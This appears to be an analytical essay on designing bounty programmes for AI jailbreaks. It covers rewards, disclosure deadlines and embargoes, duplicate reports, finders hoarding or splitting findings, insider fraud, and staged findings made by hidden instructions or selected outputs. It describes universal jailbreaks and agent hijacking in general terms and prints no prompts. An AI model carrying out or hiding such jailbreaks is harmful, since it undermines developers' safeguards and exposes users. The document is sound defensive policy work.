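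0DIN buys jailbreaks openly, but for far less than brokers offer for phone exploits. Criminals may pay for jailbreaks too, but forum adverts give only asking prices. Antipov's list of targets ranges from Windows to payment terminals but includes no AI models. This is weak evidence against a criminal market for jailbreaks, because the study looked at software exploits and jailbreak sellers might advertise elsewhere. A developer that raises its bounty to match a rumoured black-market price could easily pay too much.

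Social media is probably the more important competitor. Pliny the Liberator got a public response from Anthropic without applying to a program or signing a non-disclosure agreement. A finder who posts a jailbreak gets credit immediately, even if a developer would have rejected it as a duplicate.

Suppose Carla has a jailbreak that could earn her a $50,000 reward, but she thinks there is only a 20% chance that the developer will accept it as valid and new. Reporting it is worth $10,000 to her on average. If she values the attention from posting it at $12,000, she will post it. The developer could change her mind by raising the reward above $60,000. Or it could let her publish an account after the fix, without the dangerous details, even if her report was a duplicate. If she valued that at $6,000, reporting would be worth $16,000 to her, the same as if the reward were $80,000.

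The chance of being paid also determines whether people will search at all. If a specialist's time is worth $150 an hour and a serious attempt takes 60 hours, the attempt costs $9,000. With a 20% chance of payment, the reward has to be at least $45,000 to cover that cost. If competition from other finders cuts the chance to 10%, the minimum rises to $90,000.

Making the search easier can achieve the same thing as a larger reward. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the vulnerability market in which price was one of several influences, and paying for better search tools was a more efficient way to use up attackers' stock of secret flaws. HackerOne sells bounty services, and the model covers ordinary software, but the arithmetic is similar for jailbreaks. If free model access and good testing software cut the specialist's attempt from 60 hours to 40, a $30,000 reward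 would cover the attempt at the original 20% chance of being paid. But easier searching also attracts more competitors, which would lower that chance.

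## Deciding how long a finding stays secret and who is told

Software researchers usually reveal a vulnerability through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports it privately to the vendor, and both keep it secret during an embargo while the vendor prepares a fix. Then they publish the details, which helps users judge their risk, helps other researchers look for similar flaws, and earns the finder public credit.

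Researchers and vendors often disagree about how long a fix should take. Google's researchers used to let vendors choose the disclosure date. Project Zero (2019), the company's vulnerability research team, reports that many fixes took more than six months under that system and that some never came. Project Zero now sets a deadline and publishes the flaw when it expires, whether or not the vendor has a fix.

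### Why deadlines make vendors faster

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that decides when to release a patch and a social planner that decides how long the flaw stays secret. The vendor typically releases the patch later than is best for society, so the planner shortens the secret period to get the patch released sooner.

Suppose a vendor can fix a flaw in 30 days for $60,000 or in 90 days for $20,000. Each day without a fix causes $1,000 of expected harm, but the vendor bears only $300 of that, mostly through lost customers. The slower fix saves $40,000 but causes an extra $60,000 of expected harm, so the faster fix is better overall. But the vendor bears only $18,000 of that extra harm, so it chooses the slower fix.

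Now a researcher promises to publish on day 30, which would raise the harm to $5,000 a day and the vendor's share to $1,500. Waiting until day 90 to fix the flaw would then cost the vendor $90,000, so it pays for the faster fix and users never face the higher risk. But if no fix were possible before day 90, publishing on day 30 would add $240,000 of harm without making the fix arrive any sooner.

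Arora and colleagues find that a longer secret period does not always produce a better patch, although vendors often say they need more time to do the job properly. They also find that the planner should allow less time when some users can protect themselves with a workaround.

Project Zero's record suggests that most vendors can meet a deadline. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 vulnerabilities it had reported in time, and one vendor had become 40% faster to respond over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, and that vendor may have had other reasons to improve.

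### The deadlines now in force

Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then usually waited another 30 days for users to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a single deadline that runs from the day of the report. It is now 90 days and will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. It will publish earlier if the vendor asks, and may do so if someone else has already made the details public. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy.

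Vendors had warned Project Zero that cutting its disclosure deadline immediately would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. Some vendors might also give up on a deadline they had no chance of meeting.

Anthropic, which reports many bugs in other people's software, is moving to shorter disclosure deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a 45-day limit for most bugs, alongside the 30-day limit for serious ones that starts in January 2027. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. The policy allows more time for flaws that are hard to fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

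Silvanovich rejects setting deadlines by severity because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is true, but the expected harm from a day's delay is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so a developer still has good reason to fix serious flaws first.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* suggests how hard the shorter deadlines will be to meet. By early November 2026, it listed 46 reports from that year that were at least 90 days old. Vendors had closed 15 within 30 days, 21 within 60 and 37 within 90. At that speed, two thirds of these flaws would still be unfixed when a 30-day deadline expired. Some vendors can probably go faster, though, because a 90-day limit gave them little reason to finish in 30.

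### How rediscovery changes the right embargo

An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw. Assume that a flaw still secret today has the same chance of rediscovery tomorrow, however long it has been secret. If a share *p* of flaws is found again within *T* days, the share that nobody else has found after *t* days is:

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*)

Ablon and Bogart measured that other people rediscover about 5.7% of the flaws in a private stockpile of exploits each year. At that rate, 98.6% of flaws would still be private after 90 days (0.943^(90/365)). If people instead rediscovered half of the remaining private flaws every week, only about one in 7,400 would stay private that long.

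The constant rate is a poor assumption because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose someone rediscovers half of all flaws within a week, and the other half are as obscure as those in the stockpile. As with the constant rate, a developer would see half of its flaws rediscovered in the first week, but 49% would still be private after 90 days. The table compares these two cases with a rediscovery rate of one third in 30 days, the top of the range a new programme might start from.

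| Days since the first report | 5.7% found again in a year | A third found again in 30 days | Half found again in a week | Half easy, half obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% still private | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.5% | 67% | 5% | 50% |
| 60 | 99.0% | 44% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 90 | 98.6% | 30% | 0.01% | 49% |

The older data on Chrome and Android fit the last column better than they fit a constant rate, because most rediscoveries came within about a month. A developer should therefore start with a short embargo and reconsider it as evidence arrives. A duplicate in the first week suggests that the flaw is easy to find, while a flaw that has gone a month without a second report is more likely to be obscure.

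Duplicate reports also give a rough idea of how many people have found the flaw without reporting it. If four out of five finders report what they find, a developer with four independent reports should expect about one unreported finder. The developer can only guess what proportion of finders report, and those who don't may have no bad intentions.

Publishing an unfixed flaw can still do harm when the rediscovery rate is high, because it tells everyone about the flaw at once instead of letting people find it one at a time. It is better to respond to a high rediscovery rate by fixing the flaw sooner. Early publication makes sense if it speeds up the fix or lets users protect themselves in the meantime.

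### What open-source maintainers disagreed about in 2026

In the spring of 2026, open-source maintainers argued over whether to keep bugs secret when a language model had found them. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find such bugs, and to stop keeping them secret. The projects Stanley worked on allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but the volume of reports was causing accidental leaks. Stanley added that developers were giving secret details to public AI services when they used them to write fixes, and that working in private shut out volunteers who could have helped.

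Stanley also passed on colleagues' arguments for keeping embargoes. They said that new data took about six months to reach the public models, and that some business contracts guaranteed that customers' information would not leak to other users. Searching with these models was also slow and expensive, they added, so anyone could find a bug with AI only if they had enough time and money. Stanley ultimately advised colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

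In the discussion that Stanley started, Jacob Bachmeyer went further, arguing that projects should refuse embargoes for bugs found with language models because maintainers cannot know who else used the same tool and kept quiet. Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, made a similar case in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He wrote that attackers no longer need to wait for a published report because they can ask their own model.

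Linux adopted the strictest rule. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, proposed that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should be public. In *Documentation*, a message to the kernel's developers, Tarreau (2026) called Torvalds's reasoning "only 99.9% true", because a skilled person might guide a tool to something that nobody else would find. But Tarreau had seen up to three reports of the same issue within two days, and noted that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

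The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to treat AI-found bugs as public, but asks them not to post the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the bug. They should mention that they have one and send it privately if a maintainer asks. For bugs that are kept secret, Linux can hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. This period starts when the fix is ready, so it gives distributors time to prepare but puts no pressure on anyone to write the fix.

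Secrecy had also been producing duplicate reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* explains that people writing to the private security list could not see what others had already sent. Over two years, the list had grown from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, and maintainers spent much of their time pointing reporters to existing fixes.

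The main counterargument is that AI also speeds up attacks after publication. Bagnall, the Samba developer, pointed out in Stanley's thread that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits. This is a problem for the Linux rule, because a public report still gives attackers a clue even when it leaves out the reproducer.

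Silvanovich and Bagnall agree that attackers can quickly work out a flaw from its patch. Their conclusions are compatible because a vendor can keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, release the fix to everyone at the same time, and publish the details soon afterwards. This approach is weakest before the fix is released, because secrecy then depends on nobody else finding the flaw.

Maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, took this approach with two serious flaws in 2026. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the maintainers, security researchers and companies such as Cloudflare worked for two months and prepared protections before the flaws became public. The security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw, and another company, Wiz, found both flaws independently. The case supports both sides because a second team found the same flaws,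 but it reported them and helped with the response. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI has since used the experience to draw up a five-stage plan in which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

Publishing reports immediately may also discourage some finders. ROI AI, the company that doubted the rise in duplicates, complained in Stanley's thread that OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, had made public a report it had submitted. ROI AI said it would not have reported the bug if it had known this would happen. This is one company's complaint, but a bounty programme can avoid the problem by stating its publication rules before anyone submits a report.

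### Why jailbreaks need different publication rules

Some of the arguments about software are weaker for models that run on a developer's own servers, because users have no fix to install and outsiders can't read the change as they would read a patch. Models that people download are harder to protect. A developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies people already have, so a published jailbreak will keep working on them.

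Judging when a developer has fixed a jailbreak is also harder, because blocking one prompt may leave the underlying technique working. Silvanovich stopped making Project Zero's deadline depend on whether a bug was fixed, partly because the team and the vendor often needed several messages to agree on whether it was. An AI programme can make this easier to decide by defining a fix as a test result, such as no successes in 100 attempts on the forbidden questions, including attempts with close variants of the prompt.

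The most important difference is that publishing a jailbreak can help attackers more than publishing a software bug. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed bugs does little to help attackers, because each is usually only one part of an attack and turning it into a working exploit takes skill. Anyone can use a universal jailbreak by copying it. The model's answers may also be dangerous, even after the developer has blocked the prompt.

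A programme should therefore decide separately when to disclose the flaw's existence, a general account of how it works, and the exact prompt. Linux already separates a bug report from its reproducer, the code that triggers the bug. For flaws involving biology, the developer may never be able to publish the prompt or the answers, but it can usually publish a general account once the fix has passed its test.

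Announcing that a universal jailbreak exists is risky even without technical details, because people who learn that there is one to find have a reason to keep looking. Willis (2025) argued that a similar practice would not help attackers in the case of software, since everyone expects complex software to have vulnerabilities. Under that policy, announced in July, Project Zero would publish the name of the affected product and the date of the report within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, without technical details. An AI developer could avoid the risk by waiting until it has a fix before announcing a jailbreak, or by publishing only the number of valid reports every few months.

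A deadline puts much less pressure on a developer who knows that nobody will ever publish the dangerous details. The programme needs another way to discourage delay, such as a late fee that the developer pays to the finder. In the earlier example, the vendor saved $22,000 by waiting 60 days, so a late fee of $400 a day would make the faster fix cheaper. A finder who has already handed over everything the developer needs cannot slow the fix to collect more money. The programme could also send overdue reports to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and let it publish the developer's name and the length of the delay.

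### What the existing programmes require

0DIN has the most detailed public rules. A finder must keep a submission secret for the two weeks in which 0DIN tries to validate it. If the finder then signs a contract, the secrecy continues until the coordinated publication date. For flaws in applications built on a model, the company responsible gets up to 120 days. If 0DIN cannot reach the company after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days.

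0DIN sets no deadline for publishing flaws in the models themselves. It publishes one only when it decides the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. This protects the public from jailbreaks that still work, but one slow developer could keep a finder waiting for credit indefinitely. Publishing a general description of the flaw by a fixed date, without the prompt, would solve that.

0DIN signs a contract with the finder before it contacts the affected developer, which also delays the warning. If validation takes the full two weeks and half of all flaws are found again within one week, then three out of four will be found again before 0DIN tells the developer. For dangerous jailbreaks, 0DIN could warn the developer immediately and negotiate the payment afterwards.

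The developers' own programmes vary more. OpenAI does not say in its public announcement when the non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounty ends. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's public forms for reporting security vulnerabilities both allow public disclosure, and Anthropic's also accepts anonymous reports. Those forms are meant for ordinary security holes, which are less dangerous to publish.

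| Scheme | Secrecy | When details can become public |
|---|---|---|
| 0DIN, flaws in models | Two weeks during validation, then until publication if contracted | When 0DIN judges that mainstream models are no longer materially affected |
| 0DIN, flaws in applications | The same | After up to 120 days, or sooner if the company cannot be reached |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Non-disclosure agreement | No date in the public announcement |
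| Anthropic, bugs it reports to others from 2027 | Until the deadline, or 30 days after a patch for full technical details | After 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for others |
| Project Zero | Until the deadline | After 90 days now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |

Anthropic and Google have concluded that other companies need firm deadlines to fix software quickly. The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer should accept a deadline for fixing its own models, even if the exact prompt stays secret afterwards.

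### Reporting one flaw to several developers

Reporting a jailbreak that works on several companies' models takes a lot of paperwork. Longpre and colleagues found that the 12 reporting systems they surveyed asked for very different information, from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 for MITRE's database of attacks on AI. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

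Their alternative, FLARE-AI, lets a finder write one report and send it to many places. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and stops, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the finder fills in as few as six required fields, and the software produces a machine-readable report. The finder can download it or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies and flaw databases.

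Longpre and colleagues developed the form with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. That helped remove confusing questions, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner.

Sending a report to more people also increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 4% with two recipients and 18% with ten. Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties by default, and says that sharing them has led to leaks and slower patches. The case for sharing jailbreaks is stronger, because other developers may need to fix their own models rather than wait for somebody else's patch. The finder or a coordinator can still limit the risk by testing which models are affected, then sending the prompt only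 to the developers of those models.

Bounty rules can discourage or prevent finders from warning every affected developer. 0DIN pays only for flaws that nobody has reported, so a finder who warns the affected developers first may lose the reward. A non-disclosure agreement with one developer may stop a finder from warning another. Programmes should let participants report a flaw privately to any affected developer without losing their claim to a reward or breaking the agreement.

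### Who should pay when several developers benefit

If each developer waits for another to pay, the reward may be too small to attract anyone. Suppose a jailbreak affects four developers, and learning about it is worth $20,000 to each. A specialist making the 60-hour attempt described earlier needs a reward of at least $45,000. No single developer would pay that much, although the finding is worth $80,000 to the four together. If they split the reward equally, each would pay $11,250 and gain $8,750.

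The developers should agree on how to split the reward before anyone reports a flaw, because afterwards each has a reason to claim that the flaw barely affects its own model. Equal shares are the simplest, but a company with few users may refuse to pay as much as one with hundreds of millions. The developers could instead contribute to a common fund according to their revenue, and let an independent coordinator decide what to pay.

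A common fund also needs a shared record of when each report arrived. If Asha reports a jailbreak to one developer on Monday and Ben reports the same one to another developer on Tuesday, separate programmes would treat both as first finders. With a shared record, the coordinator would see that Ben's report is a duplicate and apply the same rule as within a single programme. The record could hold only the time, the affected models and a hash of each report until the coordinator needs to compare the reports.

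### What to tell later finders

A later finder who hears nothing may post the jailbreak, assuming that the developer has ignored the report. The programme should therefore quickly tell everyone who reports the flaw that it has a valid report and when the embargo ends. It cannot warn people who never contact it, such as the developer who unknowingly cut short the Dirty Frag embargo.

The developer does not have to tell later finders immediately that their reports are duplicates, and a programme that shares rewards should wait until the grace window closes. After that, the developer should tell each later finder that the report was a duplicate and what credit or payment they will receive.

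The embargo should end on the same date for all finders. If each new report restarted a 90-day embargo, a flaw reported every two months would never become public. If later finders could publish before the first, the first finder would gain nothing by waiting.

A later finder may never have signed an agreement with the developer, and has little reason to accept an embargo without getting something in return. The programme can offer public credit, a share of the reward if its rules allow one, and the right to publish a general account on the same day as the first finder. Wiz helped prepare the response to the PHP flaws, one of which Calif had also found. An AI developer could similarly ask a trusted second finder to help test the fix.

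In the discussion that Stanley started, Bachmeyer suggested treating duplicates as a signal to end the embargo and work faster. For a dangerous jailbreak, the developer should work faster but keep the prompt secret. It could cut a 30-day limit to seven days when a second independent report arrives, and start charging itself the late fee from then. It would first need to check that the second finder is real, since the first might invent one to make the fee start sooner.

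## Preventing finders from holding back or manufacturing findings

A finder can sometimes earn more by hoarding a flaw, which means waiting to report it. A developer can't start fixing a flaw it doesn't know about, and while the finder waits, anyone else who discovers the flaw can use it.

Suppose Asha has a jailbreak worth $25,000 today, and the developer has announced that the reward will double to $50,000 in a month. If she has a 20% chance of losing her claim before then, waiting is worth 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000 on average, so she waits. She would report immediately only if the chance of losing her claim were above 50%.

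Asha can lose her claim if somebody else reports the jailbreak first or if the developer happens to fix it. Let *h* be the chance that either happens in a given period, and *g* the expected growth in the reward over that period. Waiting pays if:

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *h*) > 1

For a period as short as a day, this is almost the same as *g* > *h*. A finder who cares only about average earnings will therefore hold a finding as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the risk of losing it. Finders who dislike risk will report sooner, and so will those who overestimate their rivals, as the scientists in Hill and Stein's survey did.

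The risk also changes over time. A jailbreak that still works after a month is probably obscure, so Asha has more reason to keep waiting. Competition can fade too. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public bounty programmes and found that discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, as researchers moved to newer programmes. On that curve, a programme receives a quarter as many discoveries in week 32 as in week 1.

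Searching with AI discourages finders from holding back flaws because rivals find the same ones sooner. If others find half of all flaws within a week, the reward would have to double every week to make waiting worthwhile.

### Rewards that rise until someone reports

Ozment's auction, in which the reward rises until someone reports a flaw, gives finders a reason to wait. Maillart and colleagues write the reward on day *t* as:

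*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ + *εt*

Here *R*₀ is the starting reward and *ε* is the daily increase. Only the first reporter is paid, so finders should report early, "but not too early". The hoarding condition shows how early. The same daily increase is a smaller percentage of a larger reward, so growth slows until it equals the daily risk *h*. A finder who already has the flaw on day 0 should report when:

*R*(*t*) = *ε* / *h*, which happens on day *t* = 1/*h* − *R*₀/*ε*

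The table applies this to a reward that starts at $10,000 and rises by $100 a day.

| Daily risk of losing the claim | Day Asha reports | Reward on that day | Chance she still has her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 400 | $50,000 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 100 | $20,000 | 61% |
| 1% | 0 | $10,000 | 100% |

With a daily risk of 0.5%, waiting raises Asha's average earnings from $10,000 to about $12,100, but it leaves the developer unaware of the flaw for up to 100 days.

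Ozment's auction makes waiting somewhat riskier because the reward resets to its starting value whenever anyone reports a flaw. If people report other flaws once every 100 days on average, Asha would wait about 40 days instead of 100. The developer could remove her reason to wait by limiting the daily increase to *h* × *R*₀, or $50 in this case. But the developer would have to guess *h*, and Maillart and colleagues point out that the level of competition and the overlap between researchers are uncertain.

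### Contests and new model releases

An annual contest can lead people to save their findings for it. Google used to hold Pwnium, a contest for attacks on its Chrome OS operating system, on one day a year. Willis (2015), in *Pwnium V*, wrote that anyone who discovered a winning attack would very likely wait for the contest, leaving users at risk and giving others time to find the same bugs. This was Google's judgement of what researchers would do, not a count of bugs they had held back. Google replaced the contest with a year-round reward of up to $50,000.

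Suppose an ordinary bounty pays $20,000 for an attack today and a contest in six months will pay $50,000. Waiting is worthwhile if the monthly risk of losing the claim is below about 14%.

A closing date can also delay reports within a contest. If judges read everything after the deadline and all finders share the prize, an early report earns no more than a late one. Even a small benefit from waiting, such as more time to improve the report, may then lead contestants to wait until the last day.

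Prizes for particular models create gaps between contests. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, then ran separate campaigns for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Someone who found a jailbreak after one campaign closed had nothing to gain by reporting it, but could win a prize by holding it back until the next campaign if it worked on the new model. OpenAI removed these gaps when it made the programme continuous in July 2026.

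The same announcement may have created another reason to wait. OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.6 and also for GPT-5.5, which participants had been testing since April 28, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Anyone who had found a jailbreak on the first day and withheld it for 72 days could have claimed twice as much. Participants couldn't have planned this without warning of the increase, but they may now expect another increase.

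Saving a jailbreak for a future model is riskier because it may not work on that model. If Asha can claim $25,000 now or try for $50,000 on a new model in two months, and her monthly risk of losing the claim is 15%, waiting has the higher expected payout only if the jailbreak has more than a 69% chance of working on the new model.

Hoarding can also distort estimates of how well higher rewards work. Wang and colleagues measured a 37% rise in bugs with Google's 2024 reward increase. If some researchers knew about the increase in advance and saved bugs for it, those bugs could account for part of the rise, and the effect on searching would be smaller than it appeared.

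### Removing the reasons to wait

Hoarding is riskiest under a first-only rule, because a finder who is beaten gets nothing. With a grace window, a hoarder who learns that someone else has reported the flaw can quickly submit it too and collect half the reward. If the only risk of waiting is that someone else reports first, the reward needs to grow only half as fast as under a first-only rule to make waiting worthwhile. This is another reason to keep the window short and the number of reports secret until it closes. However, a first-only rule leaves honest later finders unpaid and encourages rushed reports.

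Developers can also keep the reward fixed for each model version and raise it only when they release a new one. A finder then gains from holding back a flaw only if it is likely to work on the next version. But a developer that set the reward too low would have to wait for a new model to raise it.

Apple raised its rewards without encouraging finders to wait for the increase. It announced large increases before they took effect in November 2025, and promised that until it published the new terms, it would judge each new report under both the old and new rules and pay the higher amount. Without that promise, a finder might have held back an attack that needs one click from the victim, because the maximum reward for it was rising from $250,000 to $1 million.

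Apple's promise doesn't stop people from holding back findings when they expect a reward increase that the company hasn't announced. A developer could discourage this by promising to pay the difference to anyone who reported in the 90 days before an increase. If it had paid four rewards of $25,000 in that period, doubling the reward would cost it another $100,000 for findings it already had.

Finders may also hold back a partial result while they try to complete it. *CrudiTEE* (2024) designs a bounty for a similar problem in cryptocurrency wallets. The wallet splits each signing key into shares stored in separate secure processors, so a thief needs several shares to steal any money. Someone who has stolen one share can claim the bounty, sell the share or keep attacking. *CrudiTEE* models the decision of when to stop attacking as an optimal stopping problem, and sets the reward so that claiming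 it after the first share is the thief's best choice.

The wallet also replaces its shares regularly, so a hoarded share soon becomes useless. The operator holds the reward while users check for unauthorised transactions, and refuses to pay if they find any. The design assumes that attackers want only money, and its reward function depends on estimates of their costs and success rates.

An AI developer could reward partial findings in a similar way. Suppose Asha can answer three of five forbidden questions, which would earn her $5,000. She has a 30% chance of completing the jailbreak within a month, which would earn her $50,000 instead. If no rival is likely to report first, waiting is worth $18,500 on average. The developer could pay her $5,000 immediately and give her 30 days to earn the other $45,000 on a frozen copy of the model. She would lose nothing by reporting early, and the developer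 could start work on a fix for the public version.

### Paying only prompt reports of flaws in live systems

When someone promptly reports a serious bug in live code, Code4rena pays nothing for late reports of it, so anyone holding the bug back can't know when it will stop earning a reward. This rule applies only if the prompt report describes a high-severity or critical bug, includes a demonstration in code, and arrives before the client fixes the code or anyone documents the bug where contestants might see it.

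Several people can still share the reward if they all report before the fix. But contestants don't know when the client will release the fix, so one who saves a report for the last day could get no reward for it.

The exception has drawbacks. Building the demonstration takes time, which can delay the first warning. The client agrees not to fix other bugs until the contest ends, so less serious ones stay in the live code. Code4rena also hides all submissions in these contests from contestants after the deadline, and it normally skips the 48-hour period for challenging the judge's decisions. Its senior staff still review the decisions, but contestants have less chance to point out reports that the judge has grouped incorrectly.

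In an AI contest on a public model, the developer could avoid delaying the warning by accepting a rough report first and the full demonstration a few days later.

### Splitting one finding into many

A finder can also try to earn more by splitting one technique into many reports. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems. If OpenAI paid the maximum for every wording of an attack, a finder who submitted ten wordings would earn $75,000.

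The remedy is to pay once for each root cause, however many reports describe it. Code4rena's award formula counts repeated reports of one bug from the same person or team as a single report. Google's reviewers can create several bug records from one report, then merge any that have the same underlying problem. A programme that paid according to the merged records would pay a finder the same for one long report as for ten short ones covering the same problems.

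A bounty program should never pay more for a finding reported in pieces than for the same finding reported whole. OpenAI met this condition in its GPT-5 bounty, where splitting a universal jailbreak into several prompts would have earned its finder $15,000 less.

Splitting is harder to prevent if the finder spreads the reports over time. Suppose Asha has two versions of a jailbreak, and the developer pays $10,000 for any version that still works after a fix. If she reports one and there is a 50% chance that the fix misses the other, holding the second back is worth $5,000 on average. The developer would have to offer her that much more to submit both together.

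A cheaper solution is to require finders to submit every version they have tested. If the developer's logs show that Asha used the second version before her first report, that version counts as part of the first finding. She can still earn a full reward for a version she discovers after the fix. The rule won't catch someone who tests on a private copy or gives the second version to a friend to submit.

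### What the cobra story can support

There is little historical evidence for the best-known story about people manufacturing what a bounty pays for. In the story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the breeders released them when the payments stopped.

Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the cobra-breeding story through newspapers and government records. In 1872 the Madras government began paying two annas for each venomous snake. It paid for more than 1.25 million snakes in a year, then halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper reported in 1873 that some people had allegedly bred cobras, but doubted that they needed to, because wild snakes were so plentiful. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but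 cited no case.

In 1887, the Bombay government asked naturalists whether people were breeding snakes for the reward, and they replied that this was "highly improbable". They thought the rumour had probably started because people collected snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn a reward. Keeping the eggs for this reason is closer to waiting for a finding to qualify than to manufacturing one.

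Friends of Snakes Society found no documented breeding operation and no prosecution behind the story that people bred cobras to collect a bounty. The society is a conservation group that wants people to stop using the story, and the absence of records can't prove that nobody bred a cobra. *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, published by Unintended Consequences, also reports an unsuccessful search for an original source. The story therefore illustrates a possible incentive but isn't evidence that bounties usually cause fraud. Colonial records do document officials who falsified accounts or paid inflated claims in other wildlife bounties, so the better-supported lesson is to watch the people who run the programme.

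### Copied reports and planted bugs

In 2022, an employee of the bug bounty platform HackerOne committed insider fraud by reading customers' confidential vulnerability reports and resubmitting the flaws for money. The Stack reports that the employee had access to the reports from April 4 to June 23 and contacted seven customers outside the platform, using the name "rzlr". HackerOne found that the employee had set up a false account and received bounties "in a handful of disclosures" (The Hacker News, 2022).

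The fraud was hard to notice because different researchers often find the same flaw. One customer doubted that this had happened and complained to HackerOne on June 22 about a threateningly worded submission. HackerOne used its records of which employees had opened which reports to identify a suspect within 11 hours. It cut off the employee's access within a day and fired them on June 30.

The software company Sage avoided paying rzlr. When rzlr contacted it directly in May, Sage insisted on a report through HackerOne, where the report turned out to be a duplicate of another researcher's earlier one. A developer that accepts reports through several channels should therefore check every report against one record. It should also log who opens each report, so it can investigate suspicious duplicates.

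An insider could also take a finding to a different company, where it might still count as new. Cimpanu (2022), in *HackerOne discloses malicious insider incident, and nobody's surprised*, recalls that a Romanian researcher had accused HackerOne employees of doing this three years earlier. The 2022 case doesn't prove that accusation. The risk is greater for jailbreaks because they can be short enough to remember and may work on several developers' models.

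Planting a bug in order to report it is a more theoretical risk. A programmer could add a bug to a product and have a friend claim the reward, or a contractor could introduce a weakness while helping to train a model. 0DIN excludes people who work for the affected company and anyone who contributed to the flaw. An insider with a trustworthy friend could still get around these exclusions, so the developer also needs to review changes to its code and training data and record who made them. Gersbach and colleagues propose that sponsors plant artificial bugs to attract searchers, which creates a related risk because employees who know where the bugs are could tip off a participant.

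### Staged AI findings

Someone could stage an AI finding by training a model to behave badly, secretly telling it to misbehave, or selecting one alarming output from thousands. These risks are mostly theoretical so far, but staging could be very cheap. The programme has to rely on evidence that findings are genuine, because rewards low enough to make staging unprofitable would also put off real finders. The Unintended Consequences article suggests setting a snake bounty below the cost of raising a snake, but if each attempt at staging an AI finding costs one cent, 5,000 attempts cost $50, and few people would search seriously for such a small reward.

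| How someone could stage a finding | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Train the model into the behaviour | The same result on an unmodified copy that the developer runs |
| Hide an instruction to misbehave | A full log, including system instructions, settings, tools and stored memory, and a repeat from a fresh chat |
| Select one output from thousands | The total number of attempts and a rerun that supports the claimed success rate |

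The developer should verify findings on its own systems because a screenshot can't show which model produced an answer. With a downloadable model, the reporter can name the exact release, and the developer can run the same test on a clean copy.

In a jailbreak, the instructions given to the model are part of the finding. But if a finder claims that an agent pursued a harmful goal without being asked, an instruction to pursue that goal would make the claim false. The programme should tell finders which kind of behaviour it pays for and require them to submit every instruction the model received.

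Rare failures take many attempts to replicate. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 5,000 times will almost certainly see it. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again, so a few failed reruns don't prove that the reporter cheated. A one-in-1,000 failure may still deserve a reward if millions of people use the product, but the report has to state how rare it is.

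Apple avoids some disputes about evidence with Target Flags, markers built into its operating systems that a researcher can capture only by gaining a certain level of control. Apple can check a captured flag automatically and pay before it has a fix. An AI developer could similarly put a random code in a test account and pay for an attack that makes an agent reveal it. The reporter couldn't fake the result without knowing the code. This would work for leaks and hijacked agents, but an expert would still have to judge whether a jailbreak's answers about biology were correct and dangerous.

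Strict evidence rules can also exclude honest people. Someone who sees a model behave dangerously during ordinary use may not have a full log, and a log can contain private information. The programme should accept such a report as a tip and try to reproduce the behaviour itself. If it succeeds, it can pay the person who sent the tip without requiring a full log.

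## Keeping the checking of reports honest and affordable

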